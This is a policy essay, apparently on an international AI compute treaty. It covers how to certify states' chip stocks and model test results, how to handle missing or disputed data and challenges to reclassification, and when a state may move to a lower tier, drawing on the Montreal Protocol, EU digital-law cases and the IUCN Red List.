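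5. Inspection. Inspectors visit the site and a random sample of the declared ones.

Inspectors need to see the undeclared site because power use and cooling can be misleading evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts, and such sites draw the same steady current as a data centre. Obtaining power records also requires the cooperation of the electricity companies, which a government can influence. Satellites can be used without anyone's permission, but they miss small sites. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A state could therefore spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over a hundred small buildings, and only the sales records would show that the chips existed.

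If the sources still disagree after the visit, averaging them would let a state lower its own figure by declaring less. The average of State N's declaration and the sales account is 1.005 million, which would put it in the top tier. If it had declared 900,000 instead, the average would have been 990,000 and it would have stayed out.

A better rule would count every delivered chip until the state documents that it has left the country or been destroyed. Scher and colleagues similarly count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body has coordinated the certification of their destruction. If State N can't account for the missing 150,000, the board would certify 1.08 million. The rule would also give a transit country a reason to fight smuggling, because chips smuggled out would still count toward its total.

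No inventory is perfect, so the board should tolerate small gaps between the inspectors' count and the sales account. Dean and Larsen think that auditors could keep the error in a company's report of its compute use to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat, but only with measures well beyond ordinary auditing. A country with hundreds of owners would probably be harder to audit. If a treaty still adopted 6%, the board could certify the inspectors' count whenever it was within 6% of the sales account. If the undeclared site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, the inspectors' count rises to 1.03 million, which is within 5% of the sales account, and the board would certify it. If the site is a cryptocurrency mine, the count stays at 930,000, the gap is 14%, and the sales account applies.

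Sales records are much weaker evidence for a country that makes its own chips, because the government may control both the seller and the buyer. Inspectors there would have to count chips as they left the factory. Records of chips already sold are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, even after further tracing, on the order of a million frontier AI chips would still have no known owner. A country needs about that many to enter the example treaty's top tier, so the opening stock for some countries would be a guess, and the treaty would need a one-time declaration period before the account could begin.

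### Certifying a test result

The developer knows best how to get a high capability score from its model, but under a treaty its government may want a low one. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal by other researchers to divide the testing. Private auditors would run standard benchmarks, which require no more access than an ordinary user has. Public bodies with security clearances would run the tests for critical risks, which may require access to the model's weights.

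The public body would usually be the institute of the developer's own country, because governments may not let foreigners examine a secret model. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that institutes would need to recognise each other's results. This is reasonable between allies, and the British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Between rivals, each institute would decide whether its own country had to accept inspectors, and few governments would trust a rival's results. The treaty body could choose the test tasks and keep them secret until the day of the test, and foreign testers could watch the run and see the scores without access to the model's weights.

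The certificate should refer to the developer's strongest version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer could hand over a weaker version, so testers need a way to check which one they have. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, parties report their code and data before a monitored training run and must supply saved copies of the model on request, including the final one. If inspectors recorded a digital fingerprint of the final file when training ended, testers could later confirm that they had the same file. Further training would produce a new file and require a new fingerprint.

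The same procedure would cover unreleased models, because the duty to supply a model would begin when training ended, not when customers got access. If the deadline were 30 days after training, the unreleased model that Anthropic finished in July 2026 would have reached testers by August. The procedure is weak against secret training runs, which have no declared end date and which only chip inspections can reveal.

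Even a well-run test can certify only that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the British institute said in 2024 that evaluations can't act as a "certification" that a system is safe, because nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. A board can certify that a model broke into the test network, but if the model failed, the board can certify only that these testers, with these tools, didn't get it to succeed. The treaty should use different words for the two results, or governments will present the second as proof that the model is harmless.

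### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3 kilograms

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, classed states by a measured quantity. *Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, gives the test. A developing country could delay its compliance with the main controls by ten years if its yearly consumption of certain chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per head when the treaty entered into force for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. The chemicals were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

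A country of 10 million people would therefore qualify if it consumed less than 3,000 tonnes a year. The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, much as H100-equivalents weight each chip by its speed. Dividing by population was a way to be fair to large, poor countries, and negotiators have no reason to copy it in an AI treaty.

The number applied only to developing countries, which the treaty didn't define, so the parties agreed on a list at their first meeting. The list in Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) begins with Afghanistan, Albania and Algeria, and includes the Bahamas, Bahrain and Brunei, which were not poor. Consumption then determined which of the listed countries qualified. Brunei evidently fell outside the favoured class at some point, because it later asked for reclassification.

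Many governments didn't know how much they consumed, but the treaty's secretariat still had to classify them. By the fifth meeting, in 1993, some classifications needed correcting. UNEP's *Definitions and classification* lists a decision that classified certain developing countries as outside Article 5 and returned others to it that the parties had earlier placed outside.

A year later the parties set general rules in UNEP's *Decision VI/5*. The secretariat continued to classify countries provisionally on whatever information it had, but a country could keep the lighter duties for only two years without reporting its data. A country that had asked the treaty's committees for help could get an extension of up to two more years. A country also lost its status if it failed to report base-year data within a year of getting approval for its national programme and for money to build up its ozone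 office, unless the parties decided otherwise.

The decision also set rules for funding and duties after a reclassification. The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for projects in developing countries. If a country lost its status when its data arrived, the Fund kept paying for projects already approved there but approved no new ones. If a country moved into the lighter class, the parties disregarded its unpaid contributions to the Fund for the years covered by the reclassification, and the country could use whatever remained of the ten-year delay.

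The parties treated a mistake differently from a change in circumstances. They urged countries that moved into the lighter class not to ask the Fund to finance their national programmes, but exempted any country whose original classification had rested on incomplete data and proved wrong. An AI treaty will need the same distinction. A state wrongly classified as having a million H100-equivalents should get back what the error cost it, such as its inspection fees, but a state that had them and later sold its chips should not.

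Most of the listed decisions after the 1999 cut-off concern whether a country counts as developing, rather than its consumption. Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan applied for developing-country status, and Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia asked to give it up. The last five joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, which may explain their requests. So the numerical test existed alongside a category whose membership the parties always controlled by decision.

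The most useful feature for an AI treaty is that a government's place in the lighter class lapsed if it didn't report data. The time limits are too long for AI, though, because a chip stock that doubles every nine months grows more than sixfold in two years and about fortyfold in four.

### Missing, late and revised data

If a state sends no data, the treaty can leave it in its tier, move it up, or use an outside estimate. The three states below are invented, and each has missed two quarterly declarations.

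- State P's last certified stock was 600,000 H100-equivalents, and it still is. A flood destroyed the records. Outsiders estimate 650,000.
- State Q's last certified stock was 800,000. It has since opened a large site, which brings it to 1.4 million, and has stopped reporting. Outsiders haven't seen the whole site and estimate 950,000.
- State R declared no large data centre when it joined and still has none. Its statistics office has three employees.

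| Default | State P | State Q | State R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the tier | stays, correctly | stays, wrongly | stays, correctly |
| Move up | moves up, wrongly | moves up, correctly | moves up, wrongly |
| Outside estimate | stays, correctly | stays, wrongly | stays, correctly |
| Outside estimate times 1.5 | stays, correctly | moves up, correctly | stays, correctly |
| Last certified figure, increased at the world's growth rate | stays, correctly | moves up, correctly | stays, correctly |

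When a state doesn't report its data, leaving it in its tier rewards non-reporting, and moving it up punishes poor countries for having small statistics offices. Using an outside estimate is better, but it still favours a state that has hidden something, because outsiders count only what they can find. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 allows for that and gives honest states a reason to report, since their true figures will usually be lower. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol similarly replaced faulty emissions figures with cautious ones.

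The method in the last row needs no outside estimate. It applies the world's recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, or about 27% a quarter, so after two quarters State P's figure rises to 967,000 and State Q's to 1.29 million. State P would cross the threshold after a third missed quarter, which gives it about nine months to reconstruct its records. State R's figure stays at zero however long State R goes without reporting. A treaty could use whichever of the last two methods gives the higher figure, and pay for statisticians in countries like State R, as the Montreal Protocol's committees helped governments to establish their data.

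Scher and colleagues choose a harsher default for chips in monitored facilities. If inspectors can't get sufficient assurance about how the chips are being used, the owner must switch them off. That suits a treaty whose main aim is to stop dangerous training. It seems excessive for deciding a country's tier, because a late form would shut down ordinary services.

If a late declaration arrives before the secretariat compares the figures, the board can use it. If it arrives afterwards, it should count from the next quarter, and the substitute figure should stand until then. Otherwise a government could wait to see the substitute and report only if its own figure were lower.

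The Montreal parties allowed a country to correct its figures, with an explanatory note, but the correction could not change its classification for that year. This stops a government that dislikes its classification from escaping it by reporting an error afterwards. Copying the rule unchanged would be dangerous for AI, because if inspectors discovered 300,000 undeclared chips in March, the state would keep its lighter duties for the rest of the year. An upward correction should therefore take effect at once, while a downward one should wait for the next certificate unless the state wins a formal challenge.

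Figures can also change because the method for calculating them changes, as happened with ChinaTalk's estimate of how much compute China uses remotely. If the treaty's own experts change their method, the board should apply the change to every state on the same date and not reopen old certificates.

### How long a certificate should last

A certified figure starts to go out of date immediately. If states update their chip registers every 90 days, as under Scher and colleagues' draft, and inspectors take another 60 days to check them, the board may be relying on a five-month-old count just before a new certificate is issued. In five months, a stock that doubles every nine months grows by almost half, and one that doubles every four months more than doubles.

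The right interval between certificates depends on how far a state is from the threshold. The table gives the largest stock that would still be below 1 million H100-equivalents when the next certificate is due.

| Time between certificates | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 794,000 | 595,000 |
| 6 months | 630,000 | 354,000 |
| 12 months | 397,000 | 125,000 |

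A yearly certificate is thus enough for a state below about 125,000, even if it grows very fast. A treaty could require one every six months from there up to about 350,000, and every quarter above that. Most countries would need only a short yearly check, and inspectors could concentrate on perhaps a dozen. A state should also need a new certificate when it opens a site above a certain size, even if the next one isn't due yet.

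Fixed test dates suit AI models poorly, because a country's best score stays the same for months and then jumps when a developer finishes a new model. If the length of task that a country's best models can complete doubles every six months on average, a state that scores 4 hours in January would pass a 12-hour threshold in October, but a yearly test would miss this until the following January. Testing each large model when its training ends would catch it in October. The board should also renew an old model's certificate when someone finds a better way to use the model, since its score can rise without any change to the file.

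## Contesting a reclassification

A certified figure can still put a state in the wrong tier, so the example treaty gives each state a set time to object. Suppose the board certifies 1.05 million H100-equivalents for State S, just above the threshold of 1 million. Its government could object in three ways:

- The figure is wrong. A fire destroyed 80,000 H100-equivalents before the count, so the true stock is 970,000.
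- The treaty body misapplied the rule. The number of chips is right, but staff used 8-bit conversion ratios where the annex requires 16-bit ones. The correct ratios give 940,000.
- The classification doesn't fit the case. The count and the ratios are right, but the chips sit in hundreds of small sites with slow connections, and nobody could train a frontier model on them.

If State S proves that there was a fire or that the ratios were wrong, the secretariat corrects the figure and compares it with the threshold again, so the rule still decides the tier. If State S instead argues that the classification doesn't fit, it concedes that the rule produced the correct result and asks somebody to set that result aside. That person has to judge how dangerous State S is, and State S's allies and rivals will lobby just as they would before a vote.

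A treaty could bar states from arguing that a reclassification doesn't fit their case. Reclassification would then be fully automatic, but it would sometimes apply to a country that poses little danger. A rebuttable presumption is a compromise, because the state can contest its reclassification, but the treaty can limit which arguments it may make and set how strong its proof must be.

### The rebuttal procedure in the EU AI Act

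The EU AI Act has such a presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, sets out the procedure:

1. The developer may send arguments with its notification that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. They must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
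2. The Commission assesses the arguments. The developer has the burden of proof, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.
3. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer hasn't demonstrated that the model is an exception, the Commission must reject them. The model then counts as one with systemic risk.
4. The Commission can also designate a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII.
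5. A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

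Requiring developers to submit their arguments with the notification saves time, because they can't wait for an unfavourable decision before preparing their case. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the law's explanation of the procedure, adds that early contact matters most for open-source models, since protective measures may be harder to apply after release. A state also knows roughly what its declaration will show, so it could file its objection with the declaration.

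The reassessment in step 5 is available only for models that the Commission designated using the Annex, and Article 52 gives no similar right to a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed. This makes sense for a model, because the compute used to train it never goes down, but a state can sell its chips, so a treaty should let it request reassessment. The treaty would also need an exception to the requirement for new reasons. If State S found the fire brigade's report a year later, it would have new evidence of an old fire, and it should still be able to use that evidence because a correct classification should matter more than when the evidence was found.

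Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on a rebuttal. It requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a successful rebuttal would only keep a model off that list, so other developers would not learn which argument had worked. A treaty body should publish its reasons for both accepting and rejecting rebuttals, leaving out secrets, so that states in similar situations get similar results.

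### When companies challenged their classification

Two other EU laws classify companies by size, and companies have challenged both in court. The Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements stated in words, and the law presumes that it meets each one if it passes certain thresholds. The General Court (2024), the lower of the two EU courts, set them out in its judgment on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok:

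| Requirement | Presumed if |
|---|---|
| significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
| important gateway between businesses and users | at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
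| entrenched and durable position | user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

An AI treaty would need requirements in words too. If it defined the top tier only as states with a million H100-equivalents, a state above that number would have nothing to rebut. The treaty could instead define the tier, for example, as countries where somebody could train a frontier model or run one at large scale. State S could then try to show that its chips are too scattered for either, although it would probably fail to show this for running a model.

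ByteDance accepted that it had passed the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. But ByteDance argued that it should be an exception because its market value came mainly from China, many TikTok users also used other social networks, and it was a challenger to larger companies. The General Court rejected these arguments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024). It found that ByteDance's value reflected its financial capacity, and that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram even though Meta and Alphabet had launched imitations.

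The court also ruled that a company may use evidence other than numbers, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions. It did not limit companies to the figures that triggered a presumption, because that would make the presumption impossible to rebut. The law excludes arguments about how to define the market or about the efficiency of the company's conduct.

ByteDance wanted doubts alone to be enough for the Commission to open an investigation, but the court required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, points out that this standard is lower than the near-certainty that the law's words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" seemed to require.

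Companies can meet the standard. If a company's arguments are strong enough, the Commission may investigate before deciding whether to designate its service. It investigated Apple's messaging service iMessage and decided not to designate it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge*.

Meta won a case on different grounds. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the Commission designated its Marketplace service, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish. This removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users, but the Commission relied on data from the previous three years. The General Court annulled the designation in June 2026 because the Commission should have considered the facts at the time of its decision and had not properly explained what the changes meant, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's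 *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2026) reports. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026), the Commission had already withdrawn the designation in April 2025 because Marketplace no longer had enough business users, so the ruling changed little.

A state could move chips abroad a month before its classification and argue that the six-month average is out of date. The treaty should therefore specify which months count and handle later changes under its rules for moving down a tier.

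### Disputes over the count

The Digital Services Act, whose threshold is also 45 million monthly users, has led to disputes over user counts. The Commission counted more than 83 million users for the online fashion shop Zalando. Zalando claimed about 30 million, which it estimated from outside sellers' share of sales, because the law covers those sales but not sales of Zalando's own goods. The General Court let the Commission count everyone, since Zalando could not separate the people who had seen outside sellers' offers from those who hadn't, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). A government that can't separate its AI chips from other processors would be in the same position. Zalando told Euronews that it would appeal, and complained that the law had no common method for counting users.

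The pornography site Stripchat reported about 31 million users, while the Commission counted about 62 million. The site's provider had removed duplicate visits and then subtracted another 49% for people who viewed one page and left. The Commission thought its count of unique visitors already excluded enough of them. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission could reject the subtraction if it gave sufficient reasons, and that it didn't have to clean up the provider's data itself. By then the provider had recalculated the figure for the same months as 37 million.

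One assumption decided whether Stripchat was above or below the threshold. The Commission can prescribe a counting method but has not done so. In an AI treaty, an annex that fixes the conversion ratios and the treatment of broken chips would prevent many such disputes.

Amazon accepted the count but argued that the provision on very large platforms violated fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025) reports that the court found that the duties interfered with the freedom to conduct a business, but that the aim of preventing risks to society justified the interference. SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reports that Amazon said it intended to appeal.

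| Company or service | Dispute | Designation to General Court ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | does it fit the category despite 125 million users? | 10 months | company lost |
| Zalando | 83 million users or 30 million? | 28 months | company lost |
| Amazon Store | is the classification rule lawful? | 31 months | company lost |
| Messenger | should people who also use Facebook count? | 33 months | company lost |
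| Marketplace | did recent changes take it out of the category? | 33 months | company won |
| Apple's App Store | are its versions one service or several? | 34 months | company lost |
| Stripchat | 62 million users or 31 million? | 34 months | Commission could reject the 49% subtraction |

These results don't show that the Commission's counts are accurate near the threshold, because TikTok was far above it and several of the other cases weren't about the count. The cases also show how slow courts are. ByteDance got a ruling eight months after filing because it asked for an expedited procedure, while Zalando waited 26 months from the filing date given in Digital Policy Alert's *General Court of European Union dismissed Zalando’s appeal against designation*.

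ByteDance appealed in September 2024. The higher court held a hearing in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October 2026 an adviser to the court recommended dismissing the appeal. Judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, and The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that their ruling was expected in the coming months. By then the dispute had lasted more than three years.

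### Who hears a state's objection

EU companies are subject to the court's jurisdiction whether or not they consent, but states would have to agree on a forum in the treaty. They have four main options.

A technical panel could decide within weeks whether a fire destroyed the chips. It would be less suited to interpreting the treaty, and a powerful government might not accept engineers' judgement on whether that government deserves an exception. The parties' conference has more political authority, but it may meet only once a year and would decide by the kind of vote the automatic rule was meant to replace. The Montreal Protocol's parties settled classifications this way, which was tolerable in a treaty whose lighter duties lasted ten years. Arbitrators would be more independent, but a state could stall by refusing to agree on whom to appoint. An international court's ruling would carry the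 most weight but would probably take the longest.

The best choice seems to be a standing panel of engineers and lawyers whom the parties appoint for fixed terms before any dispute arises. It could hear all three kinds of objection, and a state could appeal its decisions to arbitrators only on the meaning of the treaty. Appeals from the EU's General Court are similarly limited to points of law. The panel should not hear complaints about the duties themselves. The General Court refused to consider Apple's argument that some gatekeeper obligations were illegal, because the designation wasn't based on those obligations. A government that thinks resident inspections are too intrusive should take this up with the conference.

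The burden of proof should depend on the objection. If a state disputes the count, the board should first publish its calculation. The state should then have to document any chips it wants removed from the count, because it controls the records. The panel can settle a dispute about the conversion ratios by reading the annex. A state that claims an exception should have to prove it to roughly the standard that ByteDance faced.

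Evidence for an exception should concern what the chips can do and how quickly that could change. State S could submit network plans and let inspectors check that its sites lack fast connections. A promise to use the chips peacefully shouldn't count, since a later government could break it. The fact that another state has thirty times as many chips shouldn't count either, because the threshold is an absolute number. Some evidence will be secret, so the panel needs a few members who have the state's permission to see it and can report their conclusion without revealing the details.

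The Commission's handling of ByteDance suggests short deadlines are workable. ByteDance filed its notification and arguments on 3 July 2023, received the Commission's preliminary views on 26 July and replied on 2 August. The Commission had designated it a gatekeeper by 5 September, nine weeks after filing. A treaty could allow 30 days for an objection and 60 for a decision. A stock that doubles every nine months would grow by about 26% in those 90 days. If the panel misses its deadline, the reclassification should stand. Otherwise, a state could gain by overwhelming the panel with documents.

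### Duties during the dispute

If a challenge suspends the new duties, a state gains from filing one even if it is certain to lose. The table shows what a government would gain or lose from a hopeless challenge, using Zalando's 28 months and a three-month limit. It assumes invented costs of $2 million a month for the duties and $5 million for the challenge.

| Duties suspended during the challenge | 28-month case | 3-month case |
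|---|---|---|
| all | gains $51 million | gains $1 million |
| half, by cost | gains $23 million | loses $2 million |
| none | loses $5 million | loses $5 million |

If a state must carry out its new duties while it contests a reclassification, it gains nothing from delay. A short deadline for the decision removes most of the gain even if some duties are suspended. Besides the financial gain, three months without supervision would give a state enough time for three training runs of 10^27 operations each on 1 million H100s, so the duty to submit large training runs for approval should never be suspended during a dispute.

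EU judges have mostly taken this view of interim duties. In February 2024, the General Court refused to suspend ByteDance's designation. Amazon asked for a suspension of its duty to publish details about the advertisements on its site. According to Tweakers' *EU-Hof*, the higher court accepted that publication would probably cause serious harm that a later victory could not undo, but still refused because a suspension could delay the law's aims by years.

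Irreversible harm is also the best argument for suspending some duties in an AI treaty during a dispute. The treaty body can refund a state's inspection fees if the state wins, but inspectors can't forget what they saw in a military data centre. The treaty body could install cameras and seals immediately and lock their recordings until the panel decides. Inspectors could then review what happened during the dispute if the state lost, and the treaty body would destroy the recordings unread if it won. The state would have to trust the lock, so its own engineers should be able to inspect the equipment.

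### Challenging a failure to reclassify

A state wrongly left in a lower tier has no reason to object, so if only the classified state can bring a challenge, challenges will correct wrongful moves up but not failures to move a state up. If four of ten states near the threshold belong in the top tier, an indicator with the illustrative error rates used earlier (10% false positives and 20% false negatives) would on average wrongly move up 0.6 states and miss 0.8. Even if every state wrongly moved up challenged the decision and won, an average of 0.8 states would still be missed. If the panel also wrongly released one in ten of the states correctly moved up, that average would rise to about 1.1.

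Other states should be able to challenge a failure to reclassify. They may have satellite images or sales records that the inspectors lack, and a neighbour has a strong motive to look. But a challenger may also want to harass a rival or learn where the rival's data centres are. To limit such abuse, the treaty could require specific evidence, make the accuser pay for a search that finds nothing, and give the results only to the treaty body.

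The standard of proof should be lower for starting such a check than for changing a state's tier. The kind of reasonable doubt that didn't help ByteDance could justify sending inspectors to an undeclared site, because an unnecessary visit does much less harm than a hidden data centre. The panel would then decide based on what the inspectors found, and the accused state would have to account for any chips missing from its declaration. Neither state should be able to veto the visit, although Scher and colleagues' draft would give the United States and China that power.

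## Moving a state back to a lower tier

A state that belonged in the top tier when it joined may later lose the chips that put it there. The treaty can let the state move down, or it can use a ratchet, a rule under which states can move up but never down.

### The case for a ratchet

Suppose State T has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, trains a frontier model on them and then sells every chip. It can keep a hidden copy of the weights. Its engineers still know how they trained the model, and as methods improve they may need far fewer chips next time. State T therefore keeps some of its capability even though its chip count has fallen to zero.

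A state could also drop below the threshold just long enough to get rid of its inspectors. Suppose the treaty averages chip stocks over six months. State T ships 750,000 of its chips abroad, leaves the top tier once its average has fallen to 450,000, and brings the chips back the next day. Its average then takes almost four and a half months to reach 1 million again. In that time, State T's chips could complete five training runs of 10^27 operations at 40% utilization.

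Both problems are real, but I don't think either requires a permanent rule. The main duties of the top tier, hosting inspectors and submitting training runs for approval, concern working chips. If State T's data centres are empty, inspectors have nothing to watch, and they wouldn't find a hidden file anyway. A country with equally good engineers that never owned a million chips would be in a lower tier, and it is hard to justify treating State T differently for ever. A waiting period can deal with the temporary drop.

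### The case for a way back

A rule that states can never move down a tier removes any reward for giving up chips, which the treaty should encourage. It also discourages states from joining. A government with 800,000 H100-equivalents and plans for more might accept resident inspectors while its stock is large, but refuse to accept them permanently. And if the threshold is a share of the world's chips, a state that stopped building years ago could still have the heaviest duties despite having far fewer chips than countries that have no duties.

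Part of Finke's reasoning about relaxing a whole AI agreement also applies to moving a single state to a lower tier. He expects governments to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He also thinks a state with no way out is more likely to break the rules. He surveyed eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement, but all let a party withdraw, on three months' to two years' notice.

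If the treaty allows withdrawal, a rule that states can move up a tier but never down wouldn't bind them permanently. A state that couldn't move down could leave, and the other parties would then lose its declarations and the right to inspect it.

### What wears out and what doesn't

Some well-known figures exaggerate how fast chips fail. Much of the evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI) from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average time to failure of 2.8 years from a study of Titan, and so assumes that 30% of computing capacity is lost each year. At that rate, well over half of Titan's chips would have failed within three years. But *SSH-Net* (2026), which reanalysed cleaned data on 19,319 Titan GPUs, counts only 4,220 (22%) that had a failure of either of the two main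 types. That share would be too low if operators replaced some chips as a precaution before they failed.

Cooling made a large difference to how long the chips lasted. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads from the Titan study that over 95% of the chips in the best-cooled cages survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the chips nearest the cold air still worked, compared with just over 60% of those at the top of the same cages.

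Newer chips draw more power, so Titan may be a poor guide to them. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI converts this to one failure per chip about every nine years. It treats that figure and Titan's as lower bounds on a chip's life, because a failure doesn't necessarily destroy the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes an error on Delta, a 1,168-GPU system at the University of Illinois, that put a GPU out of action for 23 hours, but a reboot cleared it. A treaty body that subtracted a chip for every recorded failure would release states too early.

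If State T bought no more chips and lost 30% of its stock each year, the stock would take about two and a half years to fall from 1.2 million to an exit threshold of 500,000. It would take about five years if the chips were all new and lasted five years on average, as Epoch AI assumes. At the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's study, reported in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, it would take about nine years. Even in the fastest case, if training efficiency tripled every year and State T's engineers had learned the new methods, the remaining 500,000 chips could do about six times as much training as the full stock could at the start.

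Owners may also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that newer chips do so much more work per watt that older ones become uneconomical to run, and reports that the rental price of an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. Companies that rent out chips disagree, though they have an interest in doing so. A co-founder of the cloud company CoreWeave, quoted by PC Gamer, says its prices for the older A100 generation rose during 2025. The head of Amazon's cloud business says it has never retired an A100 that hadn't failed, according to Fintool.

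This dispute matters more for investors than for a treaty. An owner who retires old chips because power is scarce will usually replace them with faster ones, so the country's total computing power rises. A government that wants a model badly enough can also keep running old chips at a loss.

Under a relative threshold, State T could move down much sooner. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued and State T started 20% above the threshold, it would be at half the threshold in about nine months while still running all its chips.

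An old model keeps its abilities, but other models catch up with it. If open-weight models stay as close to the frontier as they are now, anyone could probably download an equally good one within a year of State T's last training run. The weights State T kept would then no longer set it apart from other countries, which weakens the case for a ratchet. This argument doesn't apply if State T has a secret model built for a special purpose, such as hacking, or if governments have stopped developers from publishing weights.

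| Indicator | Falls in substance if | Falls only on paper if |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | chips fail, or the owner destroys them or sells them to an unrelated buyer | a company moves chips to its own site abroad, or sells them and rents them back |
| Largest cluster | the operator removes chips | the operator unplugs cables that it could reconnect |
| Data-centre power | the operator removes the supply | the operator switches chips off or installs more efficient ones |
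| Share of the world's chips | the state loses chips | other countries buy more |
| Best model's score | the state deletes every copy, which nobody can verify | the developer hides the model, or the treaty body changes the test |

### The Red List's five-year rule

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) makes it much harder to move a species to a lower threat category on its Red List than to a higher one. A species qualifies for a threatened category if it meets any one of five criteria, such as a very small population or a rapid decline, and assessors should move it up "without delay". They may move it down only if it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years.

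Under IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025), the five-year wait before a species can move to a lower category starts in the year it stopped meeting the higher category's criteria, according to the data, even if nobody assessed it then. If assessors can't identify that year, they count from the current assessment. The Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, moved down one category after a hunting ban helped its population grow from eight pairs in 1987–88 to between 56 and 68 in 1994.

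Assessors correct mistakes without the five-year wait, but they must first recheck the species against all the criteria. They must also record whether a change of category is genuine. In one of IUCN's examples, the estimate for a species rises from 150 animals to 400, but 200 of the additional animals come from an existing population that nobody had found. The species should already have been in the lower category, so IUCN counts the change as new information rather than a recovery. Likewise, State T should move down at once if inspectors had used the wrong conversion ratio, but wait if it had sold chips.

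IUCN says it classifies a species by its worst result, rather than an average, as a precaution when decisions are urgent and information is limited. It compares this to emergency doctors concentrating on the most severe symptoms. The five-year wait seems to serve a similar purpose, since a species could otherwise lose its status after one good breeding season, or one survey that overestimated its numbers, just before they fell again.

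That reason partly holds for AI, because compute estimates are also noisy and wrongly releasing a state can do more harm than wrongly keeping one. But a state kept in a higher tier pays for inspectors and exposes its secrets to them, while staying in a category places no burden on a species. The time scales are also very different. BGCI's *GTA Reassessment Guidelines* (2026), which cover trees, put the recommended interval between Red List assessments at five to ten years, so a five-year wait is no longer than the normal gap between two assessments. If chip stocks were certified every quarter under a treaty, there would be 20 certificates in five years, and a stock that doubled every nine months would grow about a hundredfold.

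A one-year waiting period, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, seems more suitable. It would make a temporary drop expensive if the state had to do without its chips. Leaving 750,000 H100s idle for a year would forgo nearly $14 billion in rent at $2.10 an hour. But a company that had only moved the chips to its own site abroad would lose very little.

### Four ways down

Suppose State T has 1.2 million H100-equivalents and sells half of them to unrelated foreign buyers. State U has the same number but moves half of them to a data centre in State V, where State U's companies still control the chips. States T and U now each have 600,000 on their territory.

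State T's sale is unlikely to be a trick. Epoch AI thinks H100s and A100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, so 600,000 two-year-old H100s would be worth around $9 billion. Few governments would give up that much computing to avoid the cost of inspectors. The buyers would need power and cooling, so most of the chips might go to one or two countries. The treaty body should add the chips to those countries' totals on the day they arrive.

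An automatic downgrade would release a state after, say, four quarters below the exit threshold. If that threshold is half the entry threshold, neither state qualifies, because a state that had more than 1 million H100-equivalents and sells half still has more than 500,000. With better measurements, drafters could raise the exit threshold to 700,000, and both states would leave the tier after a year. That would be right for State T but wrong for State U. If State V already had 300,000, it would now have 900,000, and States U and V would have 1.5 million between them with no resident inspectors.

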